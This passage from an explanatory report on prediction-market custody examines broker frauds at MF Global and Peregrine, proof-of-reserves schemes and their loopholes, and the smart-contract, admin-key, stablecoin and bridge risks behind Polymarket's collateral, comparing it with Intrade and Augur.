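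By then about $1.6 billion was missing. The Congressional Research Service's *The MF Global Bankruptcy, Missing Customer Funds, and Proposals for Reform* attributes about $900 million of this to US accounts and $700 million to customers who traded on foreign exchanges. The firm did not need to hide the shortfall for long. CME's auditors had reviewed the segregated balances that week, and CME later said that the firm moved money afterwards and told nobody until the early hours of 31 October. More than $105 billion in cash passed through MF Global in its last week, and investigators were still tracing it three months later.

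The customers eventually got back all $6.9 billion of their allowed claims, according to SIPC's *Customers See Full Assets Restored as MF Global Liquidation Ends*. Giddens had warned that this would take a successful claim in Britain, recoveries from third parties, and money from outside the segregated accounts. He funded the last payments, in April 2014, with an advance from the firm's general estate, two and a half years after the failure. So segregation did not keep the money safe, and customers recovered because the firm had other assets and there were other parties to pursue. Futures customers had no equivalent of SIPC's cover. Giddens recommended a modest fund for them and noted that more than three quarters of the firm's customers had claims below $100,000, as the American Bankruptcy Institute relayed.

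### Peregrine Financial

Russell Wasendorf, the founder of the Iowa futures broker Peregrine Financial, stole more than $215 million from its customers over about 20 years, even though regulators inspected the firm throughout. He used a printer, some software and a post office box, according to Accounting Today's *Peregrine CEO Wasendorf Gets 50 Years for Stealing $215M from Clients*.

Auditors check a bank balance by writing to the bank. Wasendorf gave Peregrine's auditors the post office box as the bank's address, collected their letters and mailed back forged confirmations. He kept the genuine statements from others at the firm. Peregrine could therefore calculate accurately each day what it owed its customers and still compare that amount with an invented bank balance. In the summer of 2012 the National Futures Association, the industry body that supervised Peregrine, moved to an electronic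 system in which banks reported balances directly. Wasendorf attempted suicide on 9 July and left a signed confession. An account that Peregrine had reported at about $225 million held about $5 million.

Peregrine's customers did much worse than MF Global's because Wasendorf had spent the money. Reuters' *Quest for Russell Wasendorf Sr.'s embezzled funds yields little* (2013) found that almost a year after the collapse, selling his assets had raised just $3.6 million for them. Customers who traded on US exchanges had recovered 37 percent by early 2014, according to farmdoc daily. Those who traded on foreign exchanges had received 85 percent and could still hope for the rest, because their $28 million formed a separate pool. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Peregrine Customers in Line to Recover Millions More* puts the total owed at $394 million, of which the trustee had returned about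 $159 million. He wanted to pay out up to $34 million more, which would bring the recovery to 49 percent.

In 2013 the CFTC tightened its rules for brokers and introduced a standard letter for banks to sign. Direct confirmation from the bank would have exposed Wasendorf's forgeries, probably within a day. It would have helped less at MF Global, where the balances were real and the firm moved the money between daily checks. In both cases the money went missing at the broker, which is a reason to prefer Ana's direct account with a clearing house, provided the clearing house does not use customers' money as MF Global did. A clearing house that takes full collateral and does no trading of its own has less reason to do that, because it has much less need for sudden cash.

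### Polymarket's two arms

Polymarket's original market keeps stakes in smart contracts, but this did not exempt it from US law. In January 2022 the CFTC fined its operator $1.4 million for offering event contracts without registering as an exchange. As with Intrade, the case was about a licence, and the regulator did not allege that customers' money was missing. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket eyes return to the US following acquisition of CFTC-licensed QCEX* recounts that the settlement required Polymarket to block American users.

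Polymarket returned to the US market by buying a licensed exchange. In July 2025 it announced that it had paid $112 million for the holding company of QCEX, which consisted of an exchange, QCX, and a clearing house, QC Clearing. The exchange now trades as Polymarket US. Its original CFTC order, issued in July, did not let brokers carry accounts for its customers. The exchange petitioned for a change, and the CFTC issued the *Amended Order of Designation* (2025) in November.

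An American trader on Polymarket US signs its *Participant Agreement* with both the exchange and the clearing house, now called Polymarket Clearing. According to the exchange's instructions for brokers, deposits are wired to a custodian and become available for trading on the next business day. The instructions also require separate accounts for brokers' customers. Kalshi uses the same kind of custody. In July 2026 the company proposed stronger safeguards for customers' funds in its clearing rules, according to *Polymarket proposes tighter consumer protection in clearing rule upgrade* (Srinivasan, 2026).

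Polymarket adopted custody because US law left it little choice, not because it compared the safety of the two designs. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Retail Derivatives Platforms Need Licenses or Partners* (2026) reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said in November 2026 that platforms offering derivatives to US retail customers, including on-chain venues, must register as an exchange or work through a licensed one. The trading volumes on Polymarket's two arms also don't show which design traders prefer, since Americans may not use the original market.

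Even so, Polymarket's US business is hard to reconcile with the claim that contracts can replace custodial exchanges everywhere. Polymarket has the most experience of running a non-custodial prediction market, yet it paid $112 million for a custodial one because that was the way to reach American customers. A regulator that wants a firm it can inspect, fine and shut down will tend to require one, whatever the code can do. Sztorc and Augur's designers worried about this power of governments, and a contract protects against it only where traders can ignore the regulator.

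### Proof of reserves

A custodial exchange can also give its customers some evidence, without a regulator, that it can cover what it owes them. A proof of liabilities shows how much it owes, and a proof of assets shows how much it controls. Exchanges call the two together proof of reserves. Mark Karpelès's transfer of coins in 2011 was only half of such a proof, because he did not show how many coins Mt. Gox owed.

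The liabilities side relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of characters called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Coinbase's *Proof of Liabilities Deep Dive* explains how an exchange can arrange customers' balances in a tree of hashes that also totals them. Suppose an exchange has four customers and owes them $1,000 in total.

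| Entry | What the exchange hashes | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ana's account number, a secret random number, $500 | $500 |
| B | Ben's account number, a secret random number, $300 | $300 |
| C | Carla's account number, a secret random number, $150 | $150 |
| D | Dan's account number, a secret random number, $50 | $50 |
| AB | A and B, with their sums | $800 |
| CD | C and D, with their sums | $200 |
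| Root | AB and CD, with their sums | $1,000 |

The exchange publishes the root and its sum. To let Ana check her balance, it sends her two entries, B with $300 and CD with $200. She hashes her own details to get A, combines A with B to get AB and $800, and combines that with CD to get the root and $1,000. If her root matches the published one, the total includes her $500. If the exchange had recorded $400 for her, her root would not have matched. A customer of an exchange with a million accounts needs only about 20 entries.

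To show what it holds, the exchange signs a message with the private keys of its wallets, and anyone can look up the balances. If the wallets hold at least $1,000, the exchange appears able to pay everyone. This works for bitcoin or stablecoins but not for dollars in a bank. Even if Kalshi published an accurate tree of what it owes, customers would still have to rely on a bank statement to confirm what it holds, and that is the kind of document Wasendorf forged.

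The exchange can leave customers out of the tree. If it holds only $950, it can omit Dan and publish a root of $950. The checks by Ana, Ben and Carla will still succeed, and only Dan can discover the omission, if he checks. If each customer has a 1 percent chance of checking, an exchange that omits 200 accounts has about a 13 percent chance of escaping notice (0.99 to the power of 200). With 1,000 accounts, the chance is below one in 20,000. But the exchange is much less likely to be caught if, instead of choosing accounts at random, it omits a few large ones whose owners have not logged in for years.

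The exchange can cheat more cleverly by inventing a customer with a negative balance. If it puts a false account with −$150 in Dan's place, CD adds up to zero and the root to $800. Only Carla, who receives the false entry for her check, sees a negative number. At FTX, Alameda had a real account with a negative balance. OtterSec's *PoRv2* (2025) describes a defence that uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. The exchange proves that no customer's net balance is negative and that the sum is right, and Ana no longer learns that a neighbour has $300. OtterSec concedes that the proof cannot show that the exchange included every customer, so customers still have to check their own entries.

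An exchange can also show two customers the same entry. Bitcoin Optech's *Proof of reserves* gives the example of two people called Alice who each have one bitcoin. Both would accept a single entry for "Alice, 1 BTC" unless the exchange gives each depositor a unique name.

On the assets side, a signature shows that the exchange controls certain coins at that moment, but not that it owns them. An exchange that owes $10,000 and has $7,000 could borrow $3,000 in the morning, sign its message and repay the loan by evening. Cobo's *Flaws of Merkle Tree Proof-of-Reserves and Thoughts on Improvement* attributes this weakness to checks that cover a single point in time and may be months apart. Customers also can't see whether the exchange has other debts or has pledged the same coins to a lender, as Chainlink's *Exploring Proof of Solvency and Liability Verification Systems* points out. Such a lender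 might be repaid before customers in a bankruptcy.

Regular proofs would still have exposed Mt. Gox's losses about two years before customers learned of them. At the end of 2011 the exchange was several hundred thousand bitcoins short, and it could hardly have borrowed that many for a proof every month without somebody asking why. Proofs would have done little to prevent the theft itself, because a thief who copies the keys can take the coins the day after the exchange truthfully shows it has them. Even a weekly proof might have missed the hole at MF Global, which opened and brought down the firm within five days. More frequent proofs shorten the time in which money can vanish unnoticed, but they don't stop the exchange, or anyone who steals its keys, from taking the money.

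## Collateral locked in a contract

The second premise of the case for smart contracts is that a program can hold the stakes so that no operator can take them. Polymarket built its market on such a program, Conditional Tokens, which the blockchain company Gnosis developed as an open standard. The contract records who owns which Yes and No tokens and holds the stablecoins that will pay the winners. According to Polymarket's *How Positions Work*, exactly one dollar of collateral backs each pair of tokens.

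### Following $100 through the contract

Before anyone can bet on the mayor's re-election, someone has to register the question. Gnosis' *Developer Guide* explains that this takes three pieces of information: the blockchain address of the oracle that will report the outcome, an identifying number for the question, and the number of possible outcomes, at most 256. The contract hashes them together to get an ID for the market. The wording of the question is stored elsewhere, and the website has to match it to the right number. Because the hash includes the oracle's address, nobody can swap in another oracle later. A report from a different address produces a different ID and has no effect on this market.

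Ana then splits $100. In one transaction, the contract takes $100 in stablecoins from her wallet and creates 100 Yes tokens and 100 No tokens for her. If any part of the transaction fails, all of it fails, so Ana cannot pay without receiving the tokens or receive them without paying.

Ana thinks the mayor will win, so she sells her 100 No tokens to Ben at $0.38. Ben pays her $38, and the contract's balance does not change. She has now spent $62 for 100 Yes tokens, the same 62 cents each that she paid when an exchange matched her with Ben.

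A few weeks later Yes trades at 70 cents, and Ana wants a smaller bet. She buys ten No tokens back from Ben at 30 cents, for $3, and merges them with ten of her Yes tokens. Merging is the reverse of splitting, so the contract destroys the ten complete sets and pays her $10. She nets $7, the same as if she had sold ten Yes tokens at 70 cents. She also sells 40 Yes tokens to Carla for $28.

The mayor wins. The oracle reports each outcome's payout as a fraction, and the fractions add up to one. Here it reports 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and holders can then redeem their tokens. Ben's 90 No tokens pay nothing. Carla redeems her Yes tokens the same day for $40. Ana forgets about her 50 Yes tokens for a year and still collects $50, because Polymarket's *Manage Positions* sets no deadline.

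| Step | Contract holds | Yes tokens | No tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone registers the question | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana splits $100 | $100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ana sells 100 No to Ben | $100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ana buys back ten No and merges ten sets | $90 | 90 | 90 |
| Ana sells 40 Yes to Carla | $90 | 90 | 90 |
| The oracle reports Yes | $90 | 90 | 90 |
| Carla redeems 40 Yes | $50 | 50 | 90 |
| Ana redeems 50 Yes | $0 | 0 | 90 |

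Leaving out trading fees, Ana has made $23 and Carla $12, and Ben has lost $35.

### Why the pool covers every payout

Until the oracle reports, the contract holds one dollar of collateral for each complete set of tokens outstanding. If *C* is the number of dollars held for this question, and *Y* and *N* are the numbers of Yes and No tokens that exist, then *C* = *Y* = *N* whatever traders do. Programmers call such a condition an invariant.

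All three numbers start at zero. A split of *a* dollars adds *a* to each of them, and a merge of *a* sets subtracts *a* from each. A sale between traders changes who owns the tokens but none of the numbers. Until the oracle reports, the contract can create tokens, destroy them or pay out collateral only through splits and merges. So the three numbers stay equal until then, after any number of operations in any order.

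If the oracle reports that each Yes token pays *q* dollars and each No token pays 1 − *q*, the contract owes *qY* + (1 − *q*)*N*. This equals *C* for any value of *q*, because *Y* and *N* both equal *C*. With 90 sets outstanding, the contract owes $90 whether the mayor wins or loses. It also owes $90 in the rare case that Polymarket calls "Unknown/50-50", when neither answer applies and every token redeems for 50 cents.

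Each redemption reduces the contract's debt and its balance by the same amount, so Ana loses nothing by redeeming a year after Carla. At an exchange with a shortfall, the order in which customers withdraw does matter.

The proof depends on some smaller rules in the code. The contract accepts only one report per question. If the oracle could report Yes, wait for Ana and Carla to redeem, and then report No, Ben could claim $90 that nobody had set aside for him. The contract also rejects splits into overlapping outcomes. In a race between candidates A, B and C, a trader can split a dollar into one token for "A or B" and one for "C". A split into "A or B" and "B or C" fails, because both tokens would pay if B won and the contract would owe $2 after receiving $1.

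Every token's ID also depends on which coin backs it. Otherwise a thief could create a worthless coin, split a million of them, and redeem the winning tokens for other people's dollars.

These rules matter more because the contract pools the collateral for all questions that use the same coin. Anyone may register a question, name themselves as its oracle and report whatever they like. But the payouts they report must add up to one, so a report can only move money between people who hold tokens in that question, and cannot reach the $90 behind the mayor's market.

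The contract may hold slightly more than it owes, because its divisions round down and it has no function to return stablecoins that someone sends by mistake without splitting them.

### The same trades in a private ledger

A custodial exchange could record every row of the table correctly, including the $90 it owes the winners, while its bank account held only $63. The records and the bank balance can differ because a transfer out of the account doesn't change the database, and at Peregrine they differed for years.

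In Conditional Tokens, a single transaction updates both the record of what the contract owes and the money it holds. On a custodial exchange, users rely on the operator to keep the two matched. With Conditional Tokens, money that Ana has not bet also stays in her wallet.

Polymarket has no special access to this contract. Collateral leaves it only through merging and redemption, and both destroy tokens that belong to the person being paid. The contract has no function that would let the company withdraw the pool, pause payouts or replace the code. Traders authorise Polymarket's exchange contracts to move tokens out of their wallets when a trade settles, but that permission doesn't cover the collateral held in this contract. Winners can get paid without Polymarket's website by calling the contract directly from the wallet that holds their tokens.

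The only privileged role is the oracle's, and even the oracle cannot send the pool to an address that holds no tokens.

The money is safe in the contract but earns nothing there. Polymarket pays a "Holding Reward" of 4 percent a year on positions in some markets, but this comes from outside the contract, and the company can change the rate at its discretion.

### What outsiders can check

The blockchain keeps a public record of each split, merge and redemption. Dune, a blockchain data company, publishes these records as tables that give the time, the holder's address, the transaction, and either the number of tokens or the sum paid out. Anyone can look up the contract's stablecoin balance at any time. Counting the tokens takes more work because the contract stores no running total. An outsider has to add up the splits and merges, including those that happen inside trades, which Dune lists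 in a separate table.

The job is large but feasible. Envio, another data company, indexed Polymarket's history from its launch in 2020 to 24 April 2026 and published it as a free dataset, which contains 1.17 billion order fills along with positions, splits, merges and redemptions.

This works like a continuous proof of reserves, and it prevents two of the tricks open to a custodial exchange. Nobody can leave Dan out, because a claim on the contract exists only as a token on the public ledger. Borrowing coins for a day would not help either, because splitting them would create matching claims, and coins sent in directly could never be recovered.

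### What the proof takes for granted

The proof describes what the code should do, so it protects money only if the code does it. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Conditional Tokens Smart Contracts* (2024), which Polymarket commissioned, reviewed a version of the code from September 2020. The audit concentrated on whether the functions work correctly and on the arithmetic that produces token IDs. The contract tells tokens apart only by their IDs, so someone who could construct a losing position with the same ID as a winning one could redeem it for other people's money.

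ChainSecurity found no problems of any severity, but it described an oddity that lets a user turn one token into any number of losing tokens once a question has resolved. The contract can combine bets on several questions by adding their IDs together as points on an elliptic curve, where every point has an opposite that cancels it out. By supplying these opposites, somebody could create a million No tokens after the mayor's win.

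The contract would owe nothing more, because a No token now pays zero, so the debt *qY* + (1 − *q*)*N* no longer depends on *N*. But other programs could lose money if they still relied on those tokens being scarce. ChainSecurity warns that outside contracts should not base their accounts on token counts after resolution, and that nobody should leave open a way to sell the worthless tokens at a profit.

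It also notes that the contract doesn't support coins such as USDT as collateral, because their transfer functions don't return the confirmation of payment that the contract requires.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence on its own. ChainSecurity stresses that it had limited time and cannot guarantee that the code is safe, and its audit left out external libraries and the scripts that put the contract on the blockchain. The contract's history may be better evidence. The contract has held collateral for Polymarket's markets since the site's early days, its code cannot change, and would-be thieves have been able to read that code throughout.

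The proof also covers the number of coins, not their value in dollars. If the stablecoin fell to 90 cents, Ana would still get 50 coins for her 50 tokens, but they would be worth $45. Polymarket switched its traders to pUSD in April 2026, and adapter contracts now convert between pUSD and the collateral that Conditional Tokens holds. Ana therefore depends on these conversions as well as the pool, and an administrator can pause the exchange of pUSD for the older coin.

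The oracle also has to report the outcome. If it never did, the $90 would be safe, but Ana, Ben and Carla could withdraw it only by pooling and merging their tokens, and they would first have to agree on how to share the money. If the oracle reported the wrong outcome, the contract could still pay in full, but the $90 would go to Ben.

### Markets with several candidates

Polymarket usually handles a question with several possible answers as a group of Yes/No markets, one for each answer. Where only one answer can be right, it links these markets and lets traders convert tokens between them. In a race between A, B and C, for example, a trader can exchange a No token on C for a Yes token on A and a Yes token on B, because either holding pays a dollar if A or B wins. An adapter contract carries out the exchange for markets on Conditional Tokens, and ChainSecurity reviewed it separately in *Code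 Assessment of the NegRiskAdapter Smart Contracts* (2024).

Conversion makes the proof depend on one more assumption. Suppose Ben splits a dollar in C's market and converts his No token into Yes tokens on A and B. He now has a Yes token on each of the three candidates, backed by only one dollar. If exactly one candidate wins, the market owes a dollar and can pay it. If the oracle reported two winners, the market would owe $2. If all three markets resolved at 50 cents, it would owe $1.50. To stay solvent, the market therefore needs Polymarket's rule for linked markets, which is that exactly one answer takes the whole payout, with no splits. An ordinary Yes/No market stays solvent as long as the reported Yes and No payouts add up to a dollar.

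### The position contracts of 2026

In 2026 Polymarket began moving to contracts of its own. The April upgrade introduced new exchange contracts and pUSD, but according to Dune the new exchange still traded the old tokens. Combos, bets that several things will all happen, went live on the new contracts on 29 May. Test markets on the new system followed on 15 September. By December, Polymarket's documentation described two ledgers, Conditional Tokens and a new contract called PositionManager.

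PositionManager records who owns which tokens and, according to Polymarket, passes each operation to one of three modules, which handle ordinary Yes/No markets, linked markets and combos. The old contract uses a hash as each token's ID, but the new one uses the market's ID followed by a single byte for the outcome, so anyone can tell from the ID which market a token belongs to.

The rules for splitting and merging are the same. 100 pUSD can be split into 100 Yes and 100 No tokens, and 100 of each can be merged back into 100 pUSD. The proof relies only on these rules, payouts that add up to one, and there being no other way for money to leave the contract. If the new code does what the documentation describes, the invariant still holds for ordinary markets.

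It also carries over to combos. Suppose Carla bets that the mayor will win and that a school bond will pass. Polymarket's *Combinatorial Positions* explains that the Yes token pays only if both happen and the No token pays in every other case, so one of the two always pays. With Conditional Tokens, Carla could already make this bet by splitting a dollar into "mayor wins" and "mayor loses", then splitting "mayor wins" into "wins and bond passes" and "wins and bond fails". But to bet against the combination she would need two tokens, "mayor loses" and "wins and bond fails", and each further condition would add another. The new contract covers every way the combination can fail with a single No token, which should make these bets much easier to trade.

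There is less evidence for the new contracts, which have held money for months rather than years. Polymarket says that several independent firms have reviewed its contracts, and it offers a reward to anyone who reports a flaw. Its description of the backing has also become less precise. A set in the old contract has exactly one dollar locked behind it, while the general description now refers to "1 pUSD of value" and adds that how the backing is held depends on the system. An outsider who wants to repeat the check has to find out where each system keeps its collateral.

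Holders of old tokens can move them to PositionManager once Polymarket has registered the question there. The module has to take each old token out of circulation when it issues the new one, or the same dollar would back two claims. Dune's tables record these migrations, so outsiders can check this too.

The new system also resolves markets differently. The old contract builds the oracle's address into the market's ID. In the new system, a contract called OracleAggregator collects results from a set of supported reporters and passes the final one to the module, so a trader also needs to know who controls that set. The original proof could treat the code as fixed, but Polymarket's current list of contracts includes proxies, which are permanent addresses that pass each call to code stored elsewhere, and an administrator may be able to replace that code.

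## Who can still freeze or change the contract

Nobody administers the Conditional Tokens contract, but Ana needs more than that to turn a winning token into a dollar. Her tokens sit in a wallet that runs Polymarket's code. She collects her winnings in pUSD, a coin whose rules Polymarket can change. pUSD is backed by USDC, which its issuer, Circle, can freeze. Even if Polymarket can't withdraw the pool behind the mayor's market, it may still be able to keep her from getting paid.

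When an operator claims to have no custody, it means that it cannot take traders' money. Suppose Ana holds 50 winning tokens. Someone who moves them, or the coins behind them, to another account has taken her money, while someone who blocks the payout has frozen it, so she still owns it but can't use it until they lift the block. Anyone who can replace the code can do either, for example by adding a function that pays them, though most new versions just fix bugs or add features. A company can also stop providing a service, such as its website, while the contracts keep running. Intrade froze balances and closed its exchange on the same day, so its members had little reason to distinguish the two, but on Polymarket they can happen separately.

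Most of these powers belong to an admin key, a private key with special rights over a contract. Developers can limit such a key by giving its powers to a multisig, a contract that acts only if, say, three of five people sign. They can also add a timelock, a contract that posts each change on the blockchain and carries it out only after a fixed wait. A timelock helps traders who notice the change and can get out before it takes effect.

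### The wallet and the exchange

A new customer gets what Polymarket calls a Deposit Wallet, a smart contract that holds her pUSD and outcome tokens and acts on messages she signs with her key. The relayer, a server that Polymarket runs, submits Ana's messages to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

Polymarket can also change the wallet's code. Wallets created since an upgrade on 29 June 2026 all look up their code at one shared address, so the company can update them all at once. A malicious update could make the wallets accept somebody else's key, letting whoever controls the shared address take what they hold. An owner can opt out by pausing her wallet, waiting out a fixed delay, tying the wallet to the current version and unpausing it. She pays the fees, and her wallet then gets no security fixes. Few customers are likely to do this.

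At least until June, Polymarket could also freeze the money of any customer with a Deposit Wallet by not relaying their instructions. Polygolem's *Smart Contracts*, a set of notes by outside developers from May 2026, reports that a wallet accepted instructions only from the factory contract that had created it, and the factory accepted them only from Polymarket's relayer. When the developers simulated a call to the factory from another address, it failed. Spending Ana's money therefore required both her signature and Polymarket's relayer.

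Owners can now send the commands to pause and opt out directly to the wallet. Under Polymarket's instructions, Deposit Wallet owners still make transfers and redemptions through the relayer, which since 11 November 2026 has passed on only transactions with Polymarket's own contracts and a short list of others. If the company ever shuts down, it will matter a great deal whether the current code also lets owners make transfers and redemptions directly.

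The exchange contract, which carries out matched trades, has an admin too. According to Polymarket, the contract includes a global pause on trading. During a pause Ana could not sell her tokens there, but she could still redeem them, because redemption does not go through the exchange. Polymarket's descriptions conflict on who can pause a single account. One describes this as an emergency measure that users can take, which takes effect after 100 blocks, or a few minutes. Polymarket's guide for programmers, *Migrating to CLOB V2* (CLOB stands for central limit order book), calls it "operator-controlled".

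### pUSD and its vault

Conditional Tokens pays out in USDC.e, an older version of USDC. An adapter contract redeems Ana's 50 tokens, exchanges the proceeds for 50 pUSD and sends them to her wallet. To create pUSD, its code moves USDC.e to an address called the vault and issues the same amount of pUSD. Unwrapping destroys the pUSD and returns coins from the vault. Polymarket says the smart contract enforces this backing, with "no fractional reserve".

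However, an admin can pause both wrapping and unwrapping. If unwrapping were paused, Ana would have almost nowhere to sell her 50 pUSD. Polymarket has no current plans to list the coin on outside exchanges, and the one trading pool listed by DIA, a company that collects blockchain data, held about $12,800.

DIA also examined pUSD's published code. The token is a proxy, so its owner can replace the code behind it. The owner is a timelock, which delays any upgrade by at least 12 hours. Ana might have only that long to notice an upgrade, work out what it did and unwrap her coins. If the administrators paused unwrapping during that time, she couldn't unwrap them before the upgrade took effect.

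The vault matters more than the token because it holds the coins backing pUSD. It is a separate smart-contract account with a single owner, and on 2 October 2026 it held about $499 million of USDC.e, against $497 million of pUSD spread over about 84,800 addresses. Such an account normally carries out whatever its owner signs, so unless somebody has added restrictions, the owner can send the coins elsewhere. The 12-hour delay on the token's code would not slow the transfer. The owner may be a multisig, which would make theft harder, but enough signers acting together could still move the coins.

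This power does not extend to stakes in older markets. When Ana splits pUSD there, the adapter converts it back into USDC.e, which is held in Conditional Tokens, outside the vault. The vault holds the coins that back deposits traders have not yet bet and winnings they have not yet withdrawn. If the new position contracts keep their collateral in pUSD, the vault also backs the stakes in those contracts.

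Polymarket's vault is still easier to check than Intrade's bank accounts were. Anyone can compare its balance with the supply of pUSD at any time, so a shortfall could not stay hidden for two years. DIA found no reserve attestation or auditor's opinion on the collateral, but the public balance provides much of the same information. However, a sufficient balance today does not prevent the owner from moving the coins tomorrow. The security firms Quantstamp and Cantina reviewed the collateral contracts, but their audits don't rule this out either, because auditors mainly look for code that departs from its design, and this design includes an owner.

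An honest owner can also lose control of a key. DIA records that at the stablecoin issuer StablR, an attacker took over a multisig that required only one of three signatures and created about $13.5 million of unbacked coins. Another attacker used a stolen key to create about 80 million unbacked units of the stablecoin USR and sold them for roughly $25 million. USR fell below 30 cents. In May 2026, a thief obtained one of Polymarket's own company keys.

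### The bridge and Circle

Polymarket presented pUSD as a way to stop depending on USDC.e. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Replaces Bridged USDC Aiming for a U.S. Relaunch* explained that USDC.e carried the risk of failures in the software connecting two blockchains, and that pUSD would remove that risk. But in May, PolyNode, a data provider for developers, found that the contract for wrapping native USDC, which Circle issues directly on Polygon, had not processed any transactions. In October, the $499 million in the vault was still USDC.e, and Polymarket tells traders that they can unwrap pUSD only into that coin.

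Falk notes in *USDC on Polygon* that tokens cannot move from one blockchain to another. Instead, a bridge holds USDC in a contract on Ethereum and issues USDC.e on Polygon to represent it. If a thief emptied the Ethereum contract, nothing would back USDC.e, even though every contract on Polygon still worked as designed. DIA lists a similar failure elsewhere, in which a forged message between blockchains released 116,500 unbacked tokens worth about $292 million. Polygon's Protocol Council, a committee that oversees the network's main contracts, can also change the bridge's code.

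Circle can blacklist an address in its USDC contract, which stops that address from sending or receiving the coin. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of payments, and Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. Circle could in principle freeze the USDC that the bridge holds on Ethereum, but then everyone who owns USDC.e would be unable to redeem it. Once Ana changes her coins into native USDC, Circle can freeze her address alone. If Polymarket moved the vault into native USDC, it would no longer need the bridge, but Circle could freeze the whole reserve more directly.

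Circle can redeem every coin for a dollar only if its reserves are intact. In March 2023 it disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves, about 8 percent, were at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC traded as low as 87 cents, and at that price Ana's 50 coins would have sold for $43.50. The price fell further than the possible loss of reserves justified, since the remaining reserves would have covered about 92 cents per coin even if Circle had recovered nothing from the bank. The US government guaranteed the bank's deposits that weekend and USDC regained its dollar price on 13 March, but anyone who had to sell on the Saturday took a loss.

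Circle redeems USDC directly mainly for businesses, so Ana would normally sell hers through an exchange such as Coinbase. Coinbase holds its customers' funds, and it suspended conversions between USDC and dollars during the same weekend. After months in a contract, Ana's stake is again a company's promise to pay for the last few minutes or days before it reaches her bank account.

Every step before that happens on Polygon, a network run by about a hundred operators called validators. If too many of them stop or disagree, nobody can redeem, transfer or trade anything. In March 2022 a faulty upgrade halted the network for about 11 hours, and in July 2025 the part that makes transactions final failed for about an hour. A halt doesn't give anyone access to the funds, but deadlines can pass during it. Polymarket usually gives people two hours to dispute a proposed outcome. If the network stopped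 for longer than that just after a false proposal, and the contract went by clock time, the dispute period could end before the network restarted.

### If the company disappeared overnight

The table assumes that Polymarket's staff permanently shut down the servers tonight and take nothing, and that Ana has a wallet she can use without the company.

| What Ana wants to do | Could she still do it? |
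|---|---|
| Hold her tokens | Yes |
| Send tokens to Carla, or sell them to her privately | Yes |
| Merge Yes and No tokens into a dollar | Yes, if she can find the matching tokens |
| Redeem winning tokens from a resolved market | Yes, with no deadline |
| Change pUSD into USDC.e | Yes, unless an admin had paused it, because nobody would be left to lift the pause |
| Trade on Polymarket's order book | No |
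| Find new Polymarket markets | No, though anyone can still register a question with Conditional Tokens |
| Get an open question resolved | Probably in older markets, less certainly in new ones |

The weakest assumption is the one about her wallet. A trader with an ordinary account, whose key signs transactions directly, can redeem tokens from an ordinary Yes/No market directly through the Conditional Tokens contract and receive USDC.e, without touching pUSD. She needs only a little POL, Polygon's own currency, to pay the network's fees. Under the May design, the owner of a Deposit Wallet would have had valid tokens but no way to move them.

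Some people have already faced a small version of this problem after Polymarket closed their accounts. *polymarket proxy recovery*, by a developer called estavadormir, offers a script for redeeming tokens held in one of the company's older wallets. The script still sends its instructions through the relayer and needs credentials from the account's settings page. Users who can't reach that page may have to ask Polymarket's support staff, who would no longer be there in the thought experiment.

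The order book would close because it runs on the company's servers and only an account with the operator's role can match orders on the exchange contract. A rival could write another exchange contract for the same tokens, although it might take a while to attract buyers. Traders with open orders would lose their place in the queue but not their money, which never left their wallets. During the upgrade of 28 April 2026, for example, Polymarket paused trading for about an hour, cancelled every open order and replaced the exchange contracts, while traders kept their tokens.

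Resolution is harder to predict. Polymarket leaves most questions to UMA, where people can propose answers and vote on disputes without the company, so questions already registered there could still get an answer. OpenZeppelin, a firm that audits smart contracts, says some of UMA's newer components depend on trusted operators and an owner who controls settings, upgrades and the movement of funds. If those people left too, a market might never resolve, and Ana and Ben would have to agree on how to split the collateral.

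Even so, this compares well with Intrade, which turned every open bet into a frozen cash balance when it closed. Polymarket's traders would keep their contracts through the shutdown, and a winning token would pay a full dollar without help from the company's owners or a bankruptcy court.

It would be worse if the operators disappeared dishonestly, because someone might leave with the key to the vault. The 50 pUSD that Ana had already collected could then become worthless. She would be safer if she still held 50 unredeemed winning tokens from an old market, because the USDC.e behind them would still be in Conditional Tokens.

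### Markets without an admin key

Augur removed nearly every power to freeze or change its contracts. They went live on Ethereum in July 2018 with an emergency switch that let the developers halt the system. Within weeks, the developers transferred control of the switch to an address that nobody can use, and after that no company could pause Augur or rewrite it.

Augur's developers therefore could not repair its contracts either, and the contracts had a flaw in how they treated questions with no proper answer. Augur declared these questions invalid and paid every outcome equally, so some people wrote defective questions on purpose. Suppose Yes looks safe at 95 cents in a market on a mayoral election, but the wording sets the closing date before the election. The person who wrote the question buys No for five cents, the market resolves as invalid, and each No token pays 50 cents. The developers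 could warn traders and change the software that displayed the markets, but not the contracts. A second version, released in July 2020, addressed the flaw by making "invalid" an outcome that people could trade. It used new contracts, and users had to move to them on their own.

A bug can cost far more than that. In November 2017 a user destroyed, apparently by accident, shared code that several hundred Ethereum wallets made by the company Parity relied on. About 514,000 ether, then worth more than $150 million, became unreachable. No admin could point the wallets to a working copy, and the Ethereum community never agreed to change the ledger to release the money. Polymarket's Deposit Wallets also rely on shared code. After a similar accident, the company could probably install a replacement the same day, but it might not be able to help owners who had opted out.

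Conditional Tokens has the same exposure as Augur. If someone found a way to drain it, Polymarket could suspend its website and exchange, but nobody could stop the contract from paying the thief. Traders would have to merge or redeem their tokens before the money ran out. The contract's long record makes this unlikely, and the lack of an admin key protects traders every day, so the old design seems a good choice for a small program that does one simple job. It is harder to justify for new code that handles combined bets and several kinds of market.

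A longer timelock would give traders more time to leave before a harmful upgrade takes effect, but it would also delay fixes, giving a thief more time to steal. Setting different rules for different actions would avoid much of this conflict. Developers could let an admin pause new deposits immediately, make upgrades wait a week, and have any pause on withdrawals expire after a few days. Pausing pUSD blocks both deposits and withdrawals, so Ana couldn't take her money out during a pause.

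## Matching orders without holding the funds

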